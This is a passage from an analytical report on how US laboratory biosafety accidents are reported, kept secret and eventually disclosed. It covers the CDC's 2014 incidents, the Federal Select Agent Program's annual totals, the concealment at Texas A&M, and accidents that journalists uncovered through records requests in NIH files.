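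Outside scrutiny probably did not force the report out. The first step toward it followed from a drug test unrelated to anthrax, and the second team would presumably have sent the same email without the anthrax inquiry. The inquiry may have made managers more willing to report the contamination once they knew about it, but the only real evidence for that is that the dates match.

The case is much stronger for the final step, from the CDC's leaders to the public. The leaders learned about the flu accident while the agency was finalising its anthrax report, according to Medical Xpress (2014), and they disclosed both on 11 July. They had a press conference to give and a congressional hearing five days later. The anthrax report also revealed older accidents that the agency had known about for years, and without the anthrax inquiry the flu accident might have gone undisclosed for as long. The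 two-day delay before publication is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the CDC would normally have told the public.

### The director's reaction

Frieden told reporters that the flu accident was "the most distressing" of the three incidents he discussed, which also included the anthrax accident and the discovery of old smallpox vials at the National Institutes of Health. According to ISHN, he said he had learned of the flu accident less than 48 hours earlier. He also said that senior leadership heard about it on 7 July, but his account of learning about it that Wednesday fits the 9 July date in the CDC's later report.

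The flu accident troubled him because it had happened in a laboratory he considered superb and because the news took six weeks to reach him, though he did not think it was the most dangerous of the accidents. Asked to explain the delay, he said, "I can think of no valid explanation," ISHN reported. He said he had heard about the anthrax problem on the day it came to light.

Frieden promised appropriate discipline for staff who knew about an accident and didn't report it promptly. He also said staff needed to feel comfortable coming forward. Those aims can conflict, because a scientist who realises after a month that an accident was reportable has to admit the delay as well as the accident. Fear of the consequences was also the main obstacle to reporting in HHS OIG's later survey.

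The CDC's investigators recommended practising with realistic scenarios and adding unauthorised transfers to the flu division's notification policy. They also asked for clearer guidance from the regulators. Reporting across the agency took longer to fix. In July 2015 Murphy entered into the record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing a *USA Today* article headlined "CDC lacked key lab incident reporting policy despite scrutiny, promises". By 2018 staff could report incidents through a central portal, according to a laboratory scientist in a CDC video transcript (2018). In 2016 GAO found that nine of the 15 agencies it reviewed had policies for high-containment laboratories that lacked at least one of six key elements, which included incident reporting.

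Frieden also told Congress that reports of further incidents could reflect a better safety culture. If so, reported accidents could rise without laboratories becoming more dangerous, because staff are hiding or overlooking fewer of them.

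## The Federal Select Agent Program's annual totals

Frieden's suggestion can be roughly checked because the government has counted reported accidents with select agents since 2003. The Federal Select Agent Program now publishes the counts every year but keeps the individual reports secret, a practice called aggregate-only reporting. The counts rose more than tenfold in the program's first seven years, probably mostly because laboratories changed what they reported. Research laboratories account for a surprisingly small share of the latest total.

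### What the regulator receives

A laboratory that discovers or suspects a theft, loss or release must notify the regulator within 24 hours and file a full written form within seven days, according to HHS OIG.

The first notice must include the time and duration of the incident, the agent and strain, the estimated quantity, and the location within the building. For a release, the laboratory also reports how many people may have been exposed, what it has done in response, and any hazard to public health. It should send the form with supporting documents, such as access logs, written procedures and the results of its own investigation. CDC staff then decide whether the event was a theft, loss or release, look for causes, and sometimes visit the laboratory. If they find problems, they write to the laboratory and keep the file open until it has fixed them.

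Within about a week of someone recognising an accident, the government should have nearly all the information a forecaster would want: the place, the agent, the number of people at risk and often the cause.

### The law that keeps the reports secret

The public cannot get these reports from the regulator because subsection (h) of 42 U.S.C. 262a, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, forbids certain federal agencies to release select agent records under the Freedom of Information Act. The ban covers registration papers, the national database of who holds which agents, security measures at particular sites, and "any notification of a release", theft or loss.

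The rule on withholding is stricter for accident notifications than for inspection reports. An agency may use subsection (h) to remove details that identify a laboratory from a requested inspection report only if it determines that publishing them would endanger public health or safety. It must withhold an accident notification in full without making that determination, however minor or old the accident.

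The ban applies only to the Departments of Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Justice and Transportation, and to other federal agencies that run registered laboratories or receive the protected information in certain ways. It does not apply to state agencies or universities, so people can still ask a state university for its own copy of the information under state law. The ban also covers only disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, so on a plain reading, an agency can still announce its own accident, as the CDC did in 2014.

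Subsection (h) also leaves agencies free to publish statistics and gives them no authority to withhold anything from Congress or its committees. A separate provision requires the two departments that run the programme to report to Congress each year on the number and nature of the notifications. Outsiders might not get even these reports in full. In 2017 John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, requested all of them. The CDC (2017) sent him 38 pages covering 2003 through 2015, with redactions under subsection (h).

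### Is the secrecy justified?

Congress passed the law in 2002, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The security argument is that accident reports could help someone plan another attack. A thief could learn from one notification which strain a laboratory has, how much of it, and roughly where it is kept. Many notifications together would show which laboratories hold plague and which have trouble keeping track of their vials.

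Keeping reports secret may also make laboratories more candid. In HHS OIG's survey, four of the 21 laboratories said fear of reputational damage was an obstacle to reporting. Such laboratories might tell a regulator more if they knew it couldn't pass their reports to a newspaper. California has since chosen a similar arrangement for reports of AI incidents.

However, much of what an accident report contains would be useless to a thief. If the programme reported that a worker at an unnamed university had pricked a finger while injecting a mouse with a select agent, readers would learn what sort of accident it was but could not find the laboratory. The programme already publishes similar descriptions of other events. In its 2024 annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program listed matters it had referred to the FBI, including a trespasser who never got into the registered area and a suspected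 phishing email. A description of a needlestick seems no more sensitive than one of a trespasser.

The case for withholding laboratories' names is stronger, but at least one prominent laboratory has published its own accident figures. The US Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, posted its safety data for 2010 and 2011 on its website, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). In 2010 its staff entered BSL-3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 34 safety incidents, 15 of which involved a possible exposure. They entered BSL-4 laboratories 11,011 times and had six incidents. USAMRIID works with some of the most dangerous known agents, so it had as much reason as any laboratory to worry about security.

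Secrecy can also make laboratories less safe. If the recipients of Dugway's anthrax had known that a 2007 shipment contained live spores, some would probably have tested their own samples and might have found the fault years earlier.

The agencies came to accept part of this argument. In a February 2016 report to Congress, they wrote that more information sharing would improve biosafety and security, and that they were looking into releasing aggregate information. That June they published their first annual report for the public. According to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016), it aimed to improve understanding of how the government keeps this work safe. They have released only totals since then. When the tenth report came out, the Federal Select Agent Program described a decade of "aggregate program data" as a sign of its dedication to transparency.

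Security is a convincing reason to withhold details of what a laboratory stores, where it stores it, and how something went missing, but a much weaker reason to withhold anonymous descriptions of releases, which make up nearly all the reports.

### The 2024 figures

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. It concluded that 231 of the releases had exposed someone. Laboratories provided 945 people with health services, ranging from symptom checks to antibiotics, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

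The 230 organisations registered to hold select agents reported only 83 of the 273 releases, so the total is not a count of accidents at laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a sample after staff have already handled it. Everyone who was nearby then needs monitoring, which is probably why unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people, or between four and five per release.

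The registered laboratories' share looks smaller still if one counts only exposures. According to the programme, the 945 people were exposed in 224 releases at 41 registered and 190 unregistered "entities". These can't be counts of laboratories, because 231 laboratories would need at least 231 releases. They are probably counts of releases, since 41 plus 190 is exactly the number of releases that exposed someone. If so, every release at an unregistered laboratory exposed somebody, but only 41 of the 83 at registered laboratories did. Those 41 are 15% of the headline total, and some may not have involved research, since 29% of registered organisations belong to state or local government.

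| 2024 | Registered | Unregistered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 | 273 |
| Releases that exposed someone | 41 (inferred) | 190 (inferred) | 231 |
| People given health services | 69 | 876 | 945 |

The annual report does not give the laboratory, agent or date for any release. It lists typical causes, such as animal bites, spills and failed equipment, but not how many releases each caused.

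Members of Congress receive more detail. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), which the conservative legal group Judicial Watch obtained through a records request, breaks down all 158 releases reported in 2020 by cause. At unregistered laboratories, 84 of the 89 releases involved someone handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Of the 69 releases at registered laboratories, 19 involved equipment failure, 16 spills, 13 problems with protective clothing or other gear, and 12 needles or other sharp objects. (A few reports fell under two causes.) One release was an escaped animal. Staff caught it, but Congress did not learn from this report what the animal was, what it carried or where it had been.

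A serious accident also adds only one to the total. In 2008 a routine test found brucellosis in a cow from a disease-free herd next to a facility that was researching the disease. The Department of Agriculture fined the facility $425,000, and the regulators suspended its research. The case is one of 103 possible releases in that year's figures, alongside bites and needlesticks that harmed nobody. The report to Congress described the case in a few lines and did not name the facility.

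### How long the totals take

The Federal Select Agent Program released its 2023 report on 23 October 2024, according to a list of publications from the programme. For accidents that laboratories reported the same day, publication came between just under ten months later (for an accident on 31 December 2023) and more than 21 months later (for one on 1 January). The first public trace of such an accident could be an increase of one in a national total.

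Other years have been slower and faster. The 2015 report, the first in the series, came out six months after the year ended. The slowest was the 2018 report, which an archived list from the Federal Select Agent Program dates to 21 January 2020, so accidents from the start of 2018 took two years to appear. (The current list gives January 2019, but that is probably a typing error, since it would mean the programme finished the report within three weeks of the year's end.)

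There was no annual public report before 2016, and Congress sometimes waited much longer than a year for figures. The first report to Congress covers February 2003 through December 2006 and is dated November 2007, so Congress waited well over four years for even a count of the earliest accidents.

As of 21 July 2026, the programme had not listed an annual report for 2025. In June it had published a separate summary of how promptly inspectors issued their reports in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). The last six annual reports came out between September and November, so the 2025 one may have appeared since. If the 2026 report follows the same schedule, a forecasting question about accidents in 2026 that closes at the end of that year will close at least eight months before the official totals are published.

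### Why the counts rose

Laboratories filed 83 reports of thefts, losses or releases from February 2003 through 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2010 they filed 275. The table separates losses from releases, using figures from the reports to Congress and the 2024 annual report. It leaves out events that turned out not to involve a select agent and some that did not meet the definition of a loss or release.

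| Year | Losses | Releases | Releases at registered laboratories | Releases at unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 28 | 46 | not given | not given |
| 2007 | 9 | 58 | not given | not given |
| 2008 | 13 | 103 | not given | not given |
| 2009 | 17 | 196 | at most 94 | at least 102 |
| 2010 | 25 | 250 | at most 97 | at least 153 |
| 2011 | 12 | 235 | 111 | 124 |
| 2012 | 9 | 238 | 110 | 128 |
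| 2013 | 20 | 199 | 107 | 92 |
| 2014 | 10 | 185 | about 93 | about 92 |
| 2015 | 12 | 201 | 90 | 111 |
| 2020 | 13 | 158 | 69 | 89 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 |

(The reports for 2008 through 2012 add up to 1,128, which appears to be the source of the often-quoted figure of 1,100 laboratory incidents.)

The early rise could mean that laboratories had more accidents, began counting more kinds of events, or had previously failed to report many accidents.

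Three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant, found that reports to their agency rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, CIDRAP News reported. Accidents are unlikely to have increased this much. Registered laboratories filed slightly under half of the 2010 reports, still several times the 2004 total from all laboratories, yet the number of people with approved access to select agents stayed at about 10,000 a year. The officials attributed the increase mainly to outreach and training, including new guidance in early 2008.

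Illnesses didn't rise either. From 2003 through 2006, five releases made seven laboratory workers ill. In 2010 two workers fell ill, in 2011 one did, and in 2012 the programme confirmed no cases. Illness is a better guide to the true number of accidents than reports are, because a worker with brucellosis is likely to see a doctor even if no one reported the accident. It is still imperfect, because prompt reporting also lets doctors give antibiotics before an infection takes hold.

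The timing supports the officials' explanation. The guidance went online on 27 February 2008, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *SA Gram*, a bulletin for laboratories. Reports rose from 71 in 2007 to 116 in 2008 and 243 in 2009. One kind of event accounts for the whole increase in releases after 2008. In 2008, laboratories reported 35 possible exposures from samples such as patients' specimens. In 2010, they reported 203 cases of people handling agents outside a safety cabinet, at least 153 of them in unregistered laboratories. The two categories are not quite the same, but all other kinds of release fell from 68 in 2008 to 47 in 2010.

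The programme also changed what it meant by a release. Its report for 2012 counted 238 potential releases and no confirmed ones, because the programme generally confirmed a release only if someone had become infected or ill. For 2014, it checked each event against the regulatory definition of a release, and 168 of 185 met it. Someone who compared the two reports without reading the definitions could conclude that releases had risen from zero to 168 in two years, even though laboratories had reported fewer potential releases.

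A change like this can have the same effect within a single laboratory. At USAMRIID, the incident rate in BSL-4 laboratories rose almost fivefold from 2010 to 2011, from 0.054% of entries to 0.261%. The institute had started recording small holes and tears in the outer layer of workers' gloves to identify poor brands.

But new guidance does not fully explain why laboratories began reporting these accidents in large numbers after 2008, because similar accidents had happened before. Between 2003 and 2006, a worker in a diagnostic laboratory caught brucellosis after handling an unidentified sample. Three others caught tularaemia, another bacterial disease, because the strain had been misidentified and they therefore worked with it at BSL-2. The programme learned of all five confirmed releases in those years because people fell ill. Presumably many other workers had similar exposures but stayed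 healthy, and few of those exposures were included in the totals.

From 2009 through 2015, laboratories reported about 1,540 possible releases, and the programme confirmed that eight of them, or about one in 190, had infected workers. If the same proportion held from 2003 through 2006, the five releases that caused illness would imply a total of very roughly 960 releases. Laboratories reported 46, or about 5% of that estimate.

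That figure is very uncertain because it depends on five cases. It is probably too pessimistic, since the later reports include milder events and early treatment probably prevented some infections. But even if the estimate of 960 is five times too high, laboratories reported only about a quarter of the events they would have reported a few years later. The calculation doesn't show whether they broke the rules or misunderstood them, as the CDC flu team did in 2014.

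Registered laboratories have reported fairly steady numbers of releases since 2011, between 69 and 111 in the years in the table. 2024 had the highest overall total but the second-lowest figure for registered laboratories. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, so releases per organisation rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.36. That rise may be an artefact, because the 2015 figure leaves out 32 spills that stayed within containment, while the 2024 figure includes 42 releases with little or no risk of exposure.

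Frieden was right that reports can increase without laboratories becoming more dangerous, though the figures don't show that laboratories became safer either. In the first few years of any new reporting scheme, a rising count may mainly reflect people learning what to report.

### Laboratories that report nothing

The totals also don't show that a minority of laboratories filed almost all the reports. From 2013 through 2015, 201 of the 275 laboratories under CDC oversight, or nearly three-quarters, reported nothing, which worried the CDC. Registered laboratories filed roughly 330 reports in those years, slightly more than one each. If every laboratory had been equally likely to have an accident, only about a third would have had none.

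This could result from many laboratories hiding accidents, but also from some doing much more hazardous work than others. A laboratory that keeps a few vials in a freezer has fewer accidents to report than one that infects animals every week.

HHS OIG's survey could not settle the question. The investigators started with 233 laboratories that had been registered throughout the three years, narrowed these to 75 that had received a renewal inspection in 2015, and picked 22 to represent a mix of sizes, types and compliance records. One had since left the programme, which left 21 respondents. A sample chosen this way can show the range of opinion among laboratories but not how common each opinion is. All 21 had been registered for at least six years, so they may have known the rules better than newer laboratories. As before, nobody had verified their answers.

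The answers about obstacles are more believable, because laboratories had nothing to gain by inventing a fear of their own regulator. Eleven of the 21 wanted the programme or the laboratories to make sure that staff could report without being punished. One respondent objected that laboratories have to report releases on the same form as thefts and losses, which makes a needlestick look like a crime. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety dean at the University of Chicago, similarly told CIDRAP News in 2013 that he supported separating exposures from thefts and losses, because some exposures are bound to happen and treating them as an occupational matter would encourage people to report them. The change would take little effort and would also make the headline total less misleading.

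The fear of punishment seems out of proportion to how often the programme now punishes anyone. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one organisation for investigation, over its inventory and records. But the law allows penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and a scientist deciding whether to report may well think about the worst case.

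The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential reporting systems that anyone can use to raise concerns about select agents, but since 2015 they have received no more than five reports a year. That could mean there is little to report, or that people who know of problems don't trust the systems or haven't heard of them.

Blood tests provide more direct evidence that the totals are incomplete. In 2015, annual screening at two laboratories found three workers with antibodies to select agents, a sign of past infection or exposure. None had been ill, and neither laboratory could identify an accident that explained the result. Two had antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, but they also worked with sheep and may have been exposed outside the laboratory. The third, who worked in a university research laboratory, had antibodies to *Brucella abortus*.

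The programme treats such a result as a release unless someone shows otherwise, but it does not require laboratories to screen their staff, and some do not. Without screening, these two laboratories could have truthfully told an inspector that they knew of no exposure.

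## Accidents found through records requests

Texas A&M University screened some of its laboratory staff, and in April 2006 a hospital told it that three of them had tested positive for the Q fever bacterium. The same month, a state laboratory confirmed that a fourth worker had brucellosis. The university reported none of this to the CDC until April 2007, when a campaign group was already asking for its records. Journalists and campaigners have since used records requests under freedom of information laws to find hundreds of other accidents, including one that had stayed out of public view for 11 years.

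### An infection at Texas A&M

The worker who caught brucellosis had a doctorate, ran a BSL-2 laboratory and normally studied tuberculosis. Colleagues wanted her help with a chamber that exposes animals to a mist of bacteria. On 9 February 2006 she cleaned the chamber after an experiment with *Brucella*. An investigation concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes, GAO told Congress in 2007. Her respirator was suitable for tuberculosis, which people usually catch by inhaling it, but her glasses fitted loosely. She had no training in handling *Brucella* and no approval to work with it, and the university had no approval to make it airborne.

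CDC inspectors made a routine visit on 22 February, 13 days after the exposure. They recorded 47 shortcomings but could hardly have found this one, because nobody at the university knew about it yet. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor thought she had flu. She remembered the *Brucella* experiment only after tests found an unidentified microbe in her blood. The state laboratory confirmed the disease on 16 April, 66 days after the exposure. (GAO gives 62 days, which doesn't match its own dates.)

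She told the university, which should have told the CDC immediately but did not. That November, GAO staff studying high-containment laboratories visited and asked whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were at the meeting, and none mentioned it.

The Sunshine Project, a nonprofit group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, uncovered the case partly by luck. It was reviewing laboratories that hoped to host a new federal biodefence facility, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The university released the crucial emails on 10 April 2007, according to the opinion site OpEdNews. The university reported the infection to the CDC that month.

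The detection lag was 66 days, and the reporting lag to the regulator was just under a year. The publication lag was close to zero only because the same records request revealed the accident to both the regulator and the public. Disclosure took 14 months in total.

### What else emerged

CDC inspectors returned to Texas A&M on 16 April 2007. Four days later the agency stopped the university's work on *Brucella*, and on 30 June it extended the order to every select agent on campus, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The CDC had never before suspended select agent work across a whole institution.

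In July the CDC sent 18 investigators. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), they found that three vials of a select agent were missing and that people without approval had had access to select agents at least seven times. They also found raised antibodies to Q fever in 17% of the people who had been in laboratories where researchers studied the bacterium that causes it. The missing vials may be the least important finding, because most reported losses turn out to be inventory issues, which is how the university's interim president, Eddie Davis, described this one in a collection of about 35,000 vials.

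In September the university released another 3,862 pages. They included an April 2004 report on a graduate student who had accidentally injected her hand with *Brucella*. She saw a doctor at once and took antibiotics, but apparently nobody told the CDC. The day after the release, Davis said he knew of no exposed workers beyond the original four (CIDRAP News, *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*, 2007). The 2004 accident was in the university's files, and federal investigators had by then been examining its laboratories for months.

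The university said it thought it had to report only confirmed illnesses. That could explain why it didn't report the Q fever cases, since Davis said none of the three workers got sick. There was also some doubt about where they had been exposed to the bacterium. One had recently worked in a clinical laboratory in China where it was present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. CDC officials still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M.

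The explanation does not cover the brucellosis, which was a confirmed illness, or the officials' silence when GAO asked them directly. It also does not account for discrepancies in the accident report. In June 2007 the Sunshine Project complained that its requests had produced a few emails about the infections but no accident report. In August the biosafety officer told GAO that he had investigated the *Brucella* case and written one. The report GAO received was dated 17 June 2006 but described incidents from 2007, and the university never explained how. Together, these facts are much stronger evidence of concealment than anything in the CDC's flu accident.

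The campaigners also drew some wrong or weak inferences from the valuable documents they obtained. The Sunshine Project's late June 2007 press release, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*, says that the university had still not reported the Q fever cases to the CDC. According to GAO, the university had filed the form on 24 April, after CDC inspectors came across the test results. The group also argued that three colleagues were unlikely to have taken such an unusual test at the same time unless they suspected an accident. A simpler explanation is that the university routinely tested the blood of people working with the bacterium.

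In February 2008 Texas A&M announced that it would pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations. A spokesman for the inspector general counted more than a dozen violations, each carrying a fine of up to $500,000, so the maximum was above $6 million. The suspension was still in force, and the university's new president said she had proposed a large fine to restart research sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that the fine would deter anyone and thought the publicity had hurt the university more.

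HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's own list of settlements, attributes the violations only to "A Texas University" and notes that parties who settle deny liability. It dates the settlement to August 2008, six months after the university's announcement. Someone with only this entry could not have resolved a forecasting question about Texas A&M.

### Why the university had to answer

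GAO wrote that the Sunshine Project had used the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the group's press release cites the Texas Public Information Act, and CIDRAP News also reported that it had used state law. The difference matters because the federal ban on releasing accident notifications applies to the CDC but not to a state university. Even without that ban, a federal request for a notification from Texas A&M would have failed, because the CDC had never received one.

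State universities sometimes redact the records they release. ProPublica found that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had deleted virus names from its high-containment laboratories' incident reports. One report concerned a safety breach in February 2016. The university afterward sent the CDC repeated updates, but neither institution would describe them. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then confirmed details of that incident and several others by email. Two institutions with records of the same accident may disagree about what is secret, so a requester who gets a redacted page from one may learn more from the other.

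State records laws also do not cover private universities or private companies, including AI developers. They did not apply to two of the accidents described below, at Washington University in St. Louis and Mount Sinai in New York. Both accidents became public through federal files.

### USA Today and the CDC's own laboratories

The Texas A&M case prompted reporters to look for accidents at other laboratories. In October 2007 the Associated Press counted more than 100 laboratory accidents and lost shipments since 2003, including some that laboratories had not reported as required, according to Katsnelson (2007) in *The Scientist*. The most persistent investigations came later from *USA Today*, mainly from its reporter Alison Young.

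In 2014 the newspaper reported more than 1,100 laboratory incidents involving potential bioterror germs from 2008 through 2012. More than half were serious enough that workers needed a medical evaluation, and workers were infected or fell ill in five of them, according to The Daily Beast's *Feds Kept Bio Lab Mishaps Under Wraps*. In two more, animals caught diseases that could have badly hurt the livestock industry. The total apparently came from the regulators' own reports to Congress, so the story probably uncovered few accidents that were new to the government. The newspaper mainly objected that outsiders could not find out which laboratories were involved.

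The newspaper tried to fill that gap in 2015 with a series called "Biolabs in Your Backyard". Its reporters gathered safety records from laboratories around the country, many through records requests. A summary in the trade publication BioPharma Dive mentions escaped rodents infected with viruses, anthrax contamination, and meat from experimentally vaccinated cattle that got into the human food supply. The reporters also found that oversight of more than 200 laboratories was fragmented and inconsistent. A collection like this is good evidence that many kinds of accident happen, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many accidents are missing from the records or how much work the laboratories did without an accident.

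Young also wanted to know which laboratories regulators had punished. The CDC had repeatedly refused to discuss its own laboratories' record, but USA Today won a Freedom of Information Act appeal and obtained documents showing that regulators had secretly suspended one of them, along with a few other laboratories. In May 2016 the CDC admitted that inspectors had cited its laboratories for serious violations six times since 2003, according to CIDRAP News' *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016). The suspended CDC laboratory, in Fort Collins, Colorado, had broken the rules in work on Japanese encephalitis virus, which has since been removed from the select agent list.

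The suspension at the CDC's Fort Collins laboratory dates from around 2007, roughly when the CDC was suspending Texas A&M. The public learned about Texas A&M within days, because the Sunshine Project obtained and released the CDC's order, but took about nine years to learn about Fort Collins. The CDC, which enforces the rules, had kept quiet about its own violation while investigating Texas A&M for failing to report. The Center for Public Integrity cites a lawmaker's account that the CDC had more violations than anyone else, though a large organisation with many laboratories would tend to have more.

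Other laboratories' names have remained secret. Judicial Watch obtained a March 2021 letter in which regulators suspended a laboratory over inventory discrepancies that had come up repeatedly since January 2019, but the recipient's name is blacked out.

Young's requests also produced incident reports from inside the CDC. Young (2017) reported in *CDC Keeps Secret Its Mishaps With Deadly Germs* that the agency took nearly two years to release them and often blacked out the name of the microbe or the entire description of the incident. In one report, the air hose of a scientist in a full-body BSL-4 suit had suddenly come loose "again". Young could judge how serious some incidents were only because CDC staff had blacked out a word in one email and left it visible in another.

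One set of emails, from February 2015, concerned a box missing from the influenza division. According to the International Business Times, the newspaper guessed from the context that the box held either a deadly bird flu or samples of a virus like the one that killed millions about a century ago. A guess is not much use for resolving a forecasting question. The delay is an even bigger problem. If every request took two years, a forecaster who filed one on the day of an accident could still be waiting when a question about that year closed.

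### Modified organisms and the NIH

A second set of federal records covers accidents with genetically modified organisms. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some of their colleagues feared that modified gut bacteria could give laboratory workers cancer. The meeting's recommendations became the basis of NIH guidelines that still apply, with revisions (The Intercept, *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research*, 2022). Institutions that take NIH money must report any mishap involving recombinant DNA to the NIH's Office of Science Policy.

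The duty to report to the NIH depends on how the organism was made, whereas the select agent rules depend on which organism it is. A laboratory has to report an accident only to the NIH if the virus is modified but not a select agent, only to the select agent regulators if it is an unmodified select agent, and to both if it is a modified select agent. For accidents reported to both, the regulators must keep their notification secret, but the NIH has released its own reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

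The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022) draws on more than 5,500 pages of these NIH documents, covering 2004 through 2021. The Intercept requested some of them, and Hammond and Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had requested others and passed them on. The files include hundreds of accidents, from spilled beakers to a sedated macaque that woke up and bit a researcher.

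The oldest accident that The Intercept described at length happened on 2 September 2011, when a ferret at Mount Sinai's medical school in Manhattan bit through a researcher's two pairs of gloves. Three days earlier, staff had infected the ferret with a recombinant strain of the 1918 flu, which killed at least 20 million people. The researcher took an antiviral drug, spent a week in quarantine at home and did not fall ill. Mount Sinai reported the bite to the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and the NIH, but the public did not find out until 1 November 2022.

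In November 2013, a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had two accidents with modified H5N1 bird flu. In the first, a researcher dropped a culture plate and splashed virus on his protective suit, which left his ankles bare. A week later, another researcher pricked a finger with a needle. The laboratory's head, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, was already the subject of public controversy over experiments that made H5N1 spread more easily between ferrets. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022) describes six weeks of angry letters and calls, during which the NIH threatened to end the laboratory's grant.

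The NIH was most alarmed by the university's quarantine plan, which it learned of because of the accidents. The university intended to quarantine every exposed researcher at home, even one who had probably inhaled the virus. Kawaoka had told the NIH earlier that year that he had a designated apartment for such cases, which the university later attributed to a misunderstanding. The university changed its plan, and the NIH let the work resume on Christmas Eve. A report of a fairly minor accident had led the university to correct a more serious fault. None of this was public while the government was deciding, in 2014, to pause funding for this kind of research.

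*USA Today* reported the needle injury 18 months later. The spill did not become public until 2021, when Klotz wrote about both accidents in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Both happened in the same laboratory within a week of each other, and the university reported both to the same office.

A graduate student at Washington University was working alone on a Saturday in September 2016 when she grazed a finger with a needle. She had just used it on a mouse infected with a recombinant strain of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause lasting arthritis. She saw no blood, washed her hands and told nobody. Four days later she had a fever, and the next day she went to hospital, where she tested positive. Her supervisor learned about the accident only then. The university told the NIH, which was concerned that the accident had gone unreported for four days. The public learned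 of it just over six years after it happened.

| Accident | Date | First public account | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, needle injury with *Brucella* | by April 2004 | September 2007 | more than 3 years |
| Texas A&M, brucellosis | 9 February 2006 | April 2007 | 14 months |
| Mount Sinai, ferret bite | 2 September 2011 | 1 November 2022 | 11 years 2 months |
| Wisconsin, H5N1 spill | November 2013 | 2021 | 7 to 8 years |
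| Wisconsin, H5N1 needle injury | November 2013 | about May 2015 | 18 months |
| Washington University, chikungunya | September 2016 | 1 November 2022 | just over 6 years |

None of these accidents became public within a year, but the table leaves out accidents that became public quickly, as the CDC's did in 2014, because finding those doesn't take a records request. The lags also depend heavily on when someone requested the records. The Mount Sinai and Washington University accidents share a publication date because The Intercept published its stories together. If it had requested the files in 2017, both lags might have been five years shorter.

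### What the files leave out

Records requests can only reveal accidents that someone wrote down. The Washington University student told no one about the needle until she was ill, so if she had stayed healthy, there would probably be no report of her accident. Klotz found seven other infections in the NIH reports from 2004 to 2017 that laboratories had at first missed or failed to report. People eventually learned of these accidents because someone became ill.

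Even when someone gets sick, the cause may be unclear. In 2018 a researcher at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory caught MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, after working with it, but couldn't recall any mishap. A University of Illinois student caught salmonella after working with it and blamed undercooked turkey. A biosafety officer first passed that on to the NIH as a possible explanation, but concluded in the formal report that the student had probably caught it in the laboratory.

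A request for information can lead an institution to report accidents missing from the official record, even when the person asking has no authority over the laboratory. In 2015 the University of Minnesota told the NIH about four accidents, one of them from 2013, that an employee had failed to report. The university discovered the lapse only because a journalist had asked its biosafety committee for information. Texas A&M also reported to the regulator only after an outside request.

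Minutes of biosafety committees are another source, because the NIH requires the institutions it funds to have such committees and to provide their minutes on request. In 2007 the Sunshine Project used them to find nine accidents, four of which had exposed workers, at BSL-3 laboratories around the country. But Hammond told The Intercept that some institutions could not produce minutes because their committees had not met in years. Minutes may also omit accidents. Texas A&M's do not mention the Q fever cases. Washington University had told the NIH that its committee would discuss needle injuries in October 2016, but the minutes of that meeting do not mention the infection. Susan Cook, the university's biosafety officer, said that most discussions of particular injuries are "too granular" for the minutes. Minutes that record no accidents therefore give a forecaster very little evidence that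 none happened.

Some laboratories aren't covered by any of these requests. A private company that takes no NIH money and works with an unmodified microbe that isn't a select agent doesn't have to report an accident under either federal scheme, and state records law doesn't apply to it. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm has advised the NIH on biosafety, told The Intercept that a billionaire could privately try to make measles more dangerous and nobody could stop it. The example is far-fetched, but he was right about the gap in the rules.

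GAO concluded that if other laboratories had breaches like those at Texas A&M, they weren't reporting them and the CDC wasn't finding them. Experts told GAO staff that nobody knew whether the case was "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". Fifteen years later, the NIH files revealed many more accidents, but most were far less serious than Texas A&M's.

### How much harm the accidents did

Reporters choose the most striking cases. The Intercept featured a pandemic virus, a modified bird flu and an infected student in its headlines, but acknowledged that many of the incidents in the files involved less dangerous microbes and that most infected nobody. One incident was a spill of seasonal flu at Tufts University. Readers who rely on the headlines alone would therefore overestimate how severe a typical accident is. The laboratories' press releases are also misleading on their own, because they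 make accidents seem less common than they are.

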